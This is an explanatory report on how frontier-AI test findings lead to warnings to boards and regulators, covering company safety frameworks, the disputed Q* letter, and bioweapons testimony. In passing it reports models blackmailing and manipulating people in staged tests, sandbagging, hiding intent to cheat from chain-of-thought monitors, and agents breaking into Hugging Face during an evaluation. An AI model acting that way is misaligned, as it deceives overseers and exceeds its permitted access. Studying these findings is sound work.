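# Which AI capability findings lead researchers to warn boards and regulators of existential risk

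## From a test result to a warning: the bodies, the evidence and the terms

Since 2023, researchers and executives at artificial intelligence companies have told boards, regulators, legislatures and journalists that something their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) can do might endanger humanity. Most of the known warnings concern two American companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. One warning followed a reported advance in reasoning. Others followed evidence that models could break into well-defended computers, get out of their test environments, do AI research, leave their real reasoning out of what they write, or help people make biological weapons.

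A warning of existential risk combines a finding with an inference. The finding is evidence from a test, an experiment or an incident, and it is a capability finding when it concerns what a system can do. Researchers have to infer the much larger danger of human extinction from this evidence, since they can't test it by experiment. People who dispute a warning may be disputing the finding or the inference, and they often don't make clear which.

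### The route from test to warning

A warning usually starts with an evaluation, in which staff or outside testers set a model a task related to a feared harm, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, and score the result. For weapons, testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do the harmful task with the model than with other tools, such as internet search. The testers then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer or a law has set in advance and that triggers extra duties once a model reaches it. Outsiders usually first see the results in a system card, the report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

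OpenAI went through these steps quickly with Astra, a model it was preparing to release in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a post dated August 7, reports that evaluations over the previous few days had pointed to a significant advance in coding and cybersecurity. Experts had given their assessments, and the night before publication the company had concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability. Treating a model as critical on that basis is a precautionary classification, because the tests have not shown that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later after more evaluations, says the company now believed that the model met it.

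There are several layers of review between the testers and the public. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes the process as of November, states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. But it states only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so an outsider can't tell which findings must be reported to them.

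Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide what it means for training and release. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, so the board normally learns of a decision after others have made it. But the board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report it through a separate channel, anonymously if they wish, and the board gets a quarterly account of these reports.

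Governance bodies differ in what they can do with a warning. A board can stop a training run, refuse a release or dismiss the chief executive, while a safety committee has only the powers the board or management gives it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can check a company's finding with its own staff and publish the results, but it cannot forbid a release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which received Anthropic's warnings to investors in late 2026, can act against a company that misleads shareholders, but judging whether a model is safe is not its job. A legislature can question witnesses under oath and change the law. An international council can bring governments together but usually depends on them to act.

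No US regulator has a general power to block a frontier model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulators to have that power. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, his proposal would have government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models, and would let regulators stop internal training as well as commercial release.

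### Five kinds of finding

The evidence behind the warnings falls into five kinds, which do not support the same conclusions.

- A capability: OpenAI believes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it step by step.
- A propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has a choice: in staged scenarios that Anthropic ran as internal tests, models manipulated and blackmailed people, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.
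- The loss of a safeguard: a model stops stating its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before an answer or action, and a monitor reading that text has nothing to catch.
- An incident in the world: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.
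- A trend: on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, on the strength of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported.

A capability result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a tester who fails to elicit a capability may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of a model's propensities are complicated by evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more prevalent than the company believes.

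A lost safeguard matters indirectly, because it reduces monitorability (how reliably an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning) and so also weakens the evidence about propensities. Incidents are the hardest findings to dismiss, though a badly built test environment may be as good an explanation for one as the model itself. Trends depend most on forecasting, but they are the only findings that can come before the dangerous system exists, which is presumably why people who want time to prepare rely on them.

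A single argument often needs several kinds of evidence. In the August report, Anthropic assesses the danger from a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, through a series of claims: its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities; the misalignment it knows about has a low expected harm; it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment; and its controls would probably limit much of the harm if those judgements were wrong. A finding against any one claim weakens the case for safety without showing that a catastrophe is near. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) likewise combines two kinds of evidence, citing the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra to explain the company's added urgency over safeguards.

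### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or damage short of extinction, and several laws define it by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage in dollars. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it.

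Companies use "catastrophic" and "existential" less strictly. Anthropic used the two together in its prospectus to investors, in a phrase quoted in the headline of The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, gives existential threats as an example, and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered catastrophic risk, including existential risk. The current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

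Most formal thresholds concern harm on that lower scale, for practical reasons. Testers can check whether a model helps someone with an undergraduate science degree through the steps towards a known weapon, but they have no comparable test for extinction. They also have no past cases to calibrate against. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power learned from accidents, but an irreversible harm would leave no chance to do that. And a company that guards against a weapon capable of killing thousands also guards against some of the routes to something worse.

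Two of Anthropic's thresholds come closer to existential risk. One covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The other covers automated research, because faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly. In both cases, the feared harm is several steps beyond anything a tester can observe. A researcher who warns of extinction because a threshold has been crossed is arguing for those steps and needs separate evidence for them.

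### How OpenAI and Anthropic set their levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest published text. It has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could introduce unprecedented new ones. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

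The safeguards required at High depend on the category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, lists security controls for all three categories. Biological and cyber models also need protection against misuse before outsiders get access, and a cyber model widely used inside OpenAI probably needs protection against its own misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. Sixteen months later, it had a model that might be at that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 18, 2026. New monitoring alone was adding about 20% in computing overhead. By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

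OpenAI's published framework sets no thresholds for some of the most discussed risks, including sandbagging, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards. It puts these in a separate group of research areas, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. A finding that a model deceives its testers could therefore alarm the staff who made the finding without crossing any threshold in the framework.

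Anthropic began in 2023 with something more like a ladder. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first policy paired levels of capability with sets of mitigations, the AI Safety Levels or ASLs, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. The rewrite of February 24, 2026 ended that arrangement. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the current version, 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, the ASLs only describe protections already in place, and there are four thresholds:

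- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse;
- enough access, independence and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage by AI systems plausible;
- automated research and development, which Anthropic for now assesses only in AI research itself.

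For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It firmly commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

Anthropic sets no fixed test score for these thresholds. Its staff weigh the evidence and argue for a conclusion about whether a model has reached one. The fourth threshold shows how much judgement this takes. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate (two years of progress in one), automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend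 seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's worked example, baseline progress combines three times the computing power with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply, so doubled progress means 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since the February rewrite and concedes that it has been hard to pin down. Earlier in February, Anthropic (2026) had already said of a previous version of the threshold that ruling it out for a new model required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The words "observe or expect" also allowed the company to declare the threshold met in November while holding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met it.

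In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate written frameworks, which may not match what the companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own. The paper's criticism of the discretion companies keep is less dated than the scores. Most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" to their largest decisions, including pauses, so an outsider who knew the test result still could not predict what the company would do.

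### The warnings that stay private

Staff mostly raise concerns in confidence, and companies rarely publish what their boards hear, so the visible cases are those that somebody leaked, published or described under oath. These cases can show which findings have prompted warnings, but not how often such findings do so, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar findings staff examined and let pass, or how many warnings a board heard and settled privately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection partly for that reason. Anthropic's rules leave the same gap. If an investigation confirms a breach of the scaling policy that involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify its board, and it "may" notify the public.

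The public cases are probably unrepresentative. Companies that publish a lot will look more alarmed than companies that publish little. Legal duties also affect what becomes public. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's November determination in its newsroom or on its policy page, only the amended filing that its share sale required. Individuals who warn publicly tend to be those willing to leave and accept the attention. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had fully vested, and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If a colleague had put the same view in a memo to the board, the public would not have known.

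## A reported advance in reasoning: the Q* letter to OpenAI's board, 2023

The letter about Q* (pronounced "Q-star") is the best known of the leaked warnings and one of the worst documented. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and within five days he had his job back. Just after his return, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery, the Q* project, that they said could "threaten humanity". No copy of the letter seems to have become public, nobody is known to have come forward as its writer, and people close to the board deny that the board received it.

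### What Reuters reported, and what it changed

The story relied on two unnamed sources. *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), a reprint by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, gives the fullest version. The agency had not seen the letter, and the staff who had supposedly written it did not reply to questions. One source said the new model had solved certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. It performed only at the level of grade-school students, but its success on these tests had made researchers very optimistic about its future. The agency could not independently verify any of this.

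Neither source specified the safety concerns in the letter. The agency itself added, as background, that computer scientists have long discussed whether machines might decide to destroy humanity. So "threaten humanity" could mean extinction or something well short of it, an ambiguity common in such warnings.

Reuters revised the story after publishing it, so outlets that republished it at different times have different versions. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried an early version, and the South China Morning Post's *Before CEO Altman’s firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough* is an intermediate one. The versions differ most on the letter's part in Altman's dismissal and on what Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told employees that Wednesday.

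| Version | The letter's part in the dismissal | What Murati told staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early (NDTV) | A "catalyst" that caused the board to remove Altman | A letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions" |
| Middle (SCMP) | A "key development" before the removal | Q* existed, and the board had received a letter before the weekend's events |
| Later (RNZ) | One of the "key developments" before the removal | A source said the company's message acknowledged Q* and a letter; OpenAI said the message only alerted staff to media stories |

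The change matters because Murati's statement was the closest thing to official confirmation. In the early version, Murati, a senior executive, tells the whole staff why the board acted. By the middle version, an OpenAI spokesperson had replied that Murati only told employees what the media were about to report, without commenting on whether it was accurate. If the spokesperson was right, Murati was repeating what reporters had just put to the company, not confirming it.

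The headline also changed. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough*, a forum post from that week, preserves the article's original web address, in which the letter "precipitated" Altman's removal. The revised headline was that researchers had warned the board "ahead of" it. The early version of the article already described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances, so the first headline overstated what the sources had said.

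Other outlets then stated the story more definitely again. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote in Fortune that the letter had informed directors of the mathematics result and had reignited tensions over the pace of commercialisation. The sources in the later Reuters text claim less. They describe a letter warning about a discovery, and one of them describes what Q* could do, but readers have to infer the connection.

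### The denials

The Verge, a technology news site, published a contrary account the same day. A person familiar with the matter told its reporter Alex Heath that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that the company's research progress had played no role in the dismissal. *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a blog post from that week, pointed out that this account had one source, while the report it contradicted had two. It also noted that people could take either side in the dispute about the letter without believing that OpenAI had made a breakthrough.

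A week later, AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarised a report by The Messenger, another news site. Two people familiar with the board's thinking had told The Messenger that the board received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. One of them may also have been The Verge's source, so there were either two or three anonymous denials against two anonymous claims, which doesn't settle much.

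The statements on the record do not establish whether researchers warned the board. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns did not precipitate the board's actions, which leaves open whether researchers had raised any concerns. Altman, interviewed after his return, called the reports "an unfortunate leak". BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* took this as a sign that the concerns in the letter were real. But Altman's words would fit equally well if staff had leaked the existence of a research project and there had been no letter. In the same interview, Murati said that the events had nothing to do with AI safety.

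The two accounts could both be partly true. Staff might have drafted a letter and not sent it, or given it to one director who did not pass it on. The researchers "sent" the letter in the early text but only "wrote" it in the later one. The sources may also have confused two documents. That autumn Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, secretly sent other directors a long memo about Altman's conduct. Someone who had heard secondhand about a damning document and knew of the excitement over Q* might have assumed the document was about Q*. This is conjecture, and no source reports it.

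The board could have learned about Q* without a letter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, which drew on reporting by The Information, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had built the system on earlier work by Sutskever, and a demonstration had been circulating inside the company for weeks. Sutskever was a director, so at least one board member probably knew more about the result than most of the staff. Pachocki and Sidor resigned after the board dismissed Altman and came back when he did, so it seems unlikely that the people closest to the discovery wanted the board to stop him.

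The technology site 9to5Mac concluded that the worry about Q* was probably confined to a few and overblown, since the vast majority of employees backed Altman. But employees had other reasons to want him back. Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

### Why school-level mathematics could worry a specialist

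Pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems without causing alarm. Hetzner explained that a calculator follows fixed instructions to a single answer, whereas a neural network learns patterns from data and produces a likely answer. A network that reliably gets the correct answer might therefore be doing something closer to reasoning.

Language models could already do school mathematics, so Q*'s ability to do it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, according to OpenAI's technical report from March 2023. If Q* deserved alarm, it had to be because of how it reached its answers and how fast it improved. The Decoder reports that the problems Q* solved had not been in its training data, and that Sutskever had started a project in 2021, called GPT-Zero, to give a language model more time and computing power for each answer.

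Mathematics suits this approach because answers can be checked. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one and discards the failures. The developer then trains the model on the successful solutions, which raises its success rate, and moves on to problems that were previously too hard. Because no human has to write out solutions, progress depends less on good human examples and more on computing power and suitable problems.

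The model has no answer key for a new problem, so it needs another way to choose among its attempts. OpenAI researchers had published one such method in 2021, in the paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, then had the first model write many solutions and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. This made up for a large difference in size, as a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did slightly better with a verifier than one with 175 billion did without.

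Specialists also had a precedent in the board game Go, where the rules determine who has won. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed it without studying human games. The name GPT-Zero may allude to AlphaGo Zero.

Outsiders also looked for clues in the name Q*, though a two-character project name was weak evidence. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, Q*(s, a) is the standard symbol for the highest expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterward. A* is a classic search algorithm that ranks each partial route by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough* recorded the popular guess that OpenAI had combined the two, and noted that it had since been refuted.

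The larger worry was that the method might work on other problems. Programs can be tested by running them, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so the same loop of attempts, checks and training could work there too. AI research consists largely of writing code and measuring whether a change improves a score. Multiple sources also told Reuters about an "AI scientist" team at OpenAI, formed from earlier coding and mathematics teams. One source said the team was working to improve models' reasoning and eventually have them do scientific work. Someone who expected each of these steps to succeed could see a school-level result as the beginning of systems that outdo human researchers and escape human control.

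Two other people familiar with the project confirmed to The Atlantic that OpenAI had the algorithm and had applied it to mathematics, but they doubted that it was a breakthrough worth existential dread. There are good technical reasons for doubt. A model that never finds a right answer has nothing to learn from, and extra attempts help less than they would if they were independent, because the model tends to repeat the same mistakes. It can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning and then learn the bad reasoning. Many questions people care about, such as whether a policy is wise, can't be checked quickly, and skill in mathematics may not carry over to them, just as AlphaGo's mastery of Go did not make it good at anything else.

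The Decoder reports that in early November Altman thought language models still needed "another breakthrough" on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across most work. But on November 16, the day before his dismissal, he told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room in the last couple of weeks as OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", though he did not name the discovery.

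The reported result concerned only what Q* could do. The fear that machines will turn on humanity also depends on their having a propensity to deceive people or resist correction, and better mathematics would not show that they have one. The researchers may have had reasons to expect trouble, but if so, those reasons were in the letter, which is not public.

### From Q* to Strawberry and o1

In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry and that the project had formerly been called Q*. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The press widely identified it as Strawberry. OpenAI hinted at the connection in its announcement, which included a sample puzzle that decodes to a sentence about the number of Rs in "strawberry". The credits for o1 also list Pachocki and Sidor among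 the project's leaders and Sutskever among its foundational contributors.

Reports link the project's names, and there is documented overlap between the people who worked on the 2023 project and the 2024 model. The claim that the model uses the 2023 algorithm is still an inference, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a description of Q*, and a research team can keep a code name while replacing nearly all of the underlying method.

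If the inference is right, the researchers' optimism in 2023 was well founded. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding contest for American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. A specialist who had seen the method work on easier problems would have hoped for or feared this kind of improvement, so the elementary level of the mathematics was a poor reason to dismiss the reports.

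Before releasing o1, OpenAI assessed it under the first version of its Preparedness Framework and rated its overall risk as medium, on a scale from low to critical. It rated the model medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. A developer's assessment of its own product deserves some caution, and a medium rating in 2024 is weak evidence of what the same line of research could produce later. Still, on the tests OpenAI had, the first released model that plausibly descended from Q* was not close to a catastrophic capability, let alone an existential one.

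### Why the board dismissed Altman

Even if the letter existed and its writers were right about the method, it might have had nothing to do with Altman's dismissal. The board said it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, wrote soon afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow OpenAI's work.

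After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI summarised the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board acted because trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is the most direct denial of the Q* theory on record, but OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot see the evidence behind it. Altman has recalled that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved has contradicted him.

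More detail emerged from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company in 2024 over its turn to profit-making. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. Sutskever confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, after at least one of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss him.

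The timing also counts against Q* as the cause. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports the same from his appearance at the trial. A result from the autumn of 2023 cannot explain a wish that was already a year old. It could in principle have brought the decision forward, but Sutskever explained the timing differently. He said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly" with Altman, and a series of departures had produced one.

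Sutskever's memo includes a passage about Pachocki, one of the scientists credited with Q*, whom Altman had recently promoted to director of research. Sutskever testified that his complaint was that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. The dispute was about authority, and in the published testimony Sutskever doesn't connect it to the capabilities of Pachocki's models.

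In one section of the memo, Sutskever did raise a safety matter. He alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought of the "DSB", a safety board that reviewed new models. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial product that OpenAI announced in early November 2023. In a deposition that the court heard in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. This is very probably the same episode. Musk's lawyer went further at the trial and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian local news site, reports that he put this to an expert witness as something he expected to prove.

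Sutskever's evidence on this point is weak. He got the story from Murati and did not ask Kwon about it. Under questioning, he said that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The allegation concerned a chief executive's honesty about a safety procedure and did not depend on GPT-4 Turbo being dangerous.

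Q* does not come up in the published part of the deposition. That proves little, since the transcript is an excerpt with long gaps, one of them about 130 pages. Lawyers arguing over a nonprofit's duties also had little reason to ask about an unreleased reasoning project.

The trial testimony is better evidence because witnesses explained the decision directly. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) quote Toner's recorded testimony that there was "no one single cause" for the decision. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the process began when Sutskever confided in her. A longer extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* adds that two members of his inner management team had raised concerns about his management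 and his manipulation of board processes.

McCauley told the court that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies and repeated crises, and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. But she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she recalls that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

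Safety was still part of the directors' reasoning, though less dramatically than the Q* story suggested. A part-time board depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company's models can do and how staff have tested them. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her complaint that directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. McCauley testified that doubts about the nonprofit's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". For directors who expected much more powerful systems, a chief executive they couldn't trust to inform them was a serious problem, whether or not Q* itself was cause for worry.

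The former directors wanted to show that they had acted for good reasons, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to deny that a dangerous discovery lay behind the crisis. But both sides agree that the issue was trust, even though they disagree about almost everything else in the affair, including whether Altman deserved to be fired. The claim in the first Reuters headline, that a letter about a breakthrough caused Altman's firing, is therefore very probably false. The weaker claim in the revised story, that such a letter was one grievance among many, is harder to rule out, but neither Toner nor McCauley has been reported as supporting it.

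### Aschenbrenner's memo on security

The same board received another warning in 2023, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has since described it publicly. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He first showed the memo to colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident several weeks later, he sent it to members of the board.

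No AI-specific law then protected an employee who took concerns to the board. By Aschenbrenner's account, managers were unhappy that he had gone to the directors, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, ostensibly for leaking information. He had shared a planning document on safety and security with three outside researchers, which he regarded as normal practice, and he says the company told him the memo was a main reason he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI has not denied that he raised security concerns, but it denies that they led to his departure and disputes his description of its security.

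Aschenbrenner's memo contained no capability finding. He needed to show only that future models would be worth stealing and that OpenAI could not protect them, not that any existing model was dangerous. Directors who doubted him could have hired a security firm to test the company's defences. To assess a letter about Q*, they would have had to judge whether success on school mathematics was a sign of danger to humanity. There was no agreed test for that, and by McCauley's account the directors had no confidence in what the chief executive told them.

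## Help with biological weapons: from Senate testimony to company risk levels

Company leaders and former staff have warned about biological weapons on the record since 2023, first in Senate hearings and later in the documents that companies publish with each new model. The Q* letter, by contrast, reached the public as a rumour. Outsiders can check much of the evidence on biological weapons, but not all of it, because publishing the details of how a model helps someone make a weapon would help others do the same.

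### Two warnings to the same subcommittee

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he explained that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply that knowledge, and found that they could for some steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years, models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces, making many more people capable of a large-scale attack.

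Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, describes the method in more detail. Biosecurity experts spent over 150 hours red-teaming the model (deliberately trying to get harmful output from it), using a version without the public product's monitoring. In most areas the model seldom produced detailed, accurate, expert-level information, but in some it often did, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic thought a model could help malicious users work faster and do things they could not do with the internet alone, though it said both effects were "likely small today".

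The forecast relied on the pace of progress. Amodei estimated that the number of chips behind each model was growing by 2 to 5 times a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient every year. Multiplying these rates gives 32-fold growth over two years at the low end and 8,000-fold growth over three years at the high end. But this is growth in the inputs to a model, and it doesn't show how many missing steps a model with 32 times the inputs could fill in. To predict that, Amodei had only the finding that larger models did better and an assumption that the improvement would continue.

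He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He said the officials and researchers already briefed had all found the results disquieting. Anthropic did not publish the steps it had tested, the scores, or how often the answers were correct. Withholding these details was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a senator who skipped the briefing had to trust a company with a commercial interest in seeming both powerful and responsible.

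Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Amodei called the prospect "a grave threat to U.S. national security" in spoken remarks quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. He asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release. More than three years later, Congress had not done so, and he was still asking for something similar.

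William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI after three years, testified to the same subcommittee on September 17, 2024, five days after OpenAI released the first version of o1. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) calls o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

The finding was already public. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* quotes the same statement about experts from OpenAI's system card, which gave it as the reason for a "medium" rating. OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-4o as low. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* explains that the rating went no higher than medium because such experts already know a great deal and, in OpenAI's view, non-experts could not use the models to create a threat. Saunders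 left out that qualification. His claim of a "first" is also doubtful, since Amodei had told the subcommittee 14 months earlier that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps.

Saunders's more serious charge was that OpenAI had repeatedly put release ahead of rigour in testing, though he granted that it had pioneered parts of that work. He saw "a real risk" that the company would miss dangerous capabilities in later models. He was in a position to know, but his written statement gives no example of a rushed test. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post from the following month (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), makes a narrower criticism that readers could check. It argues that tests showing that o1 helped trained experts did not settle whether it could help a novice.

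Neither Amodei nor Saunders presented biological weapons as an existential risk. Amodei discussed existential risk as a longer-term problem of highly autonomous systems. Saunders spoke of "catastrophic harm". Human extinction comes up only in an open letter attached to his testimony, whose signatories link it to losing control of AI.

### How testers measure uplift

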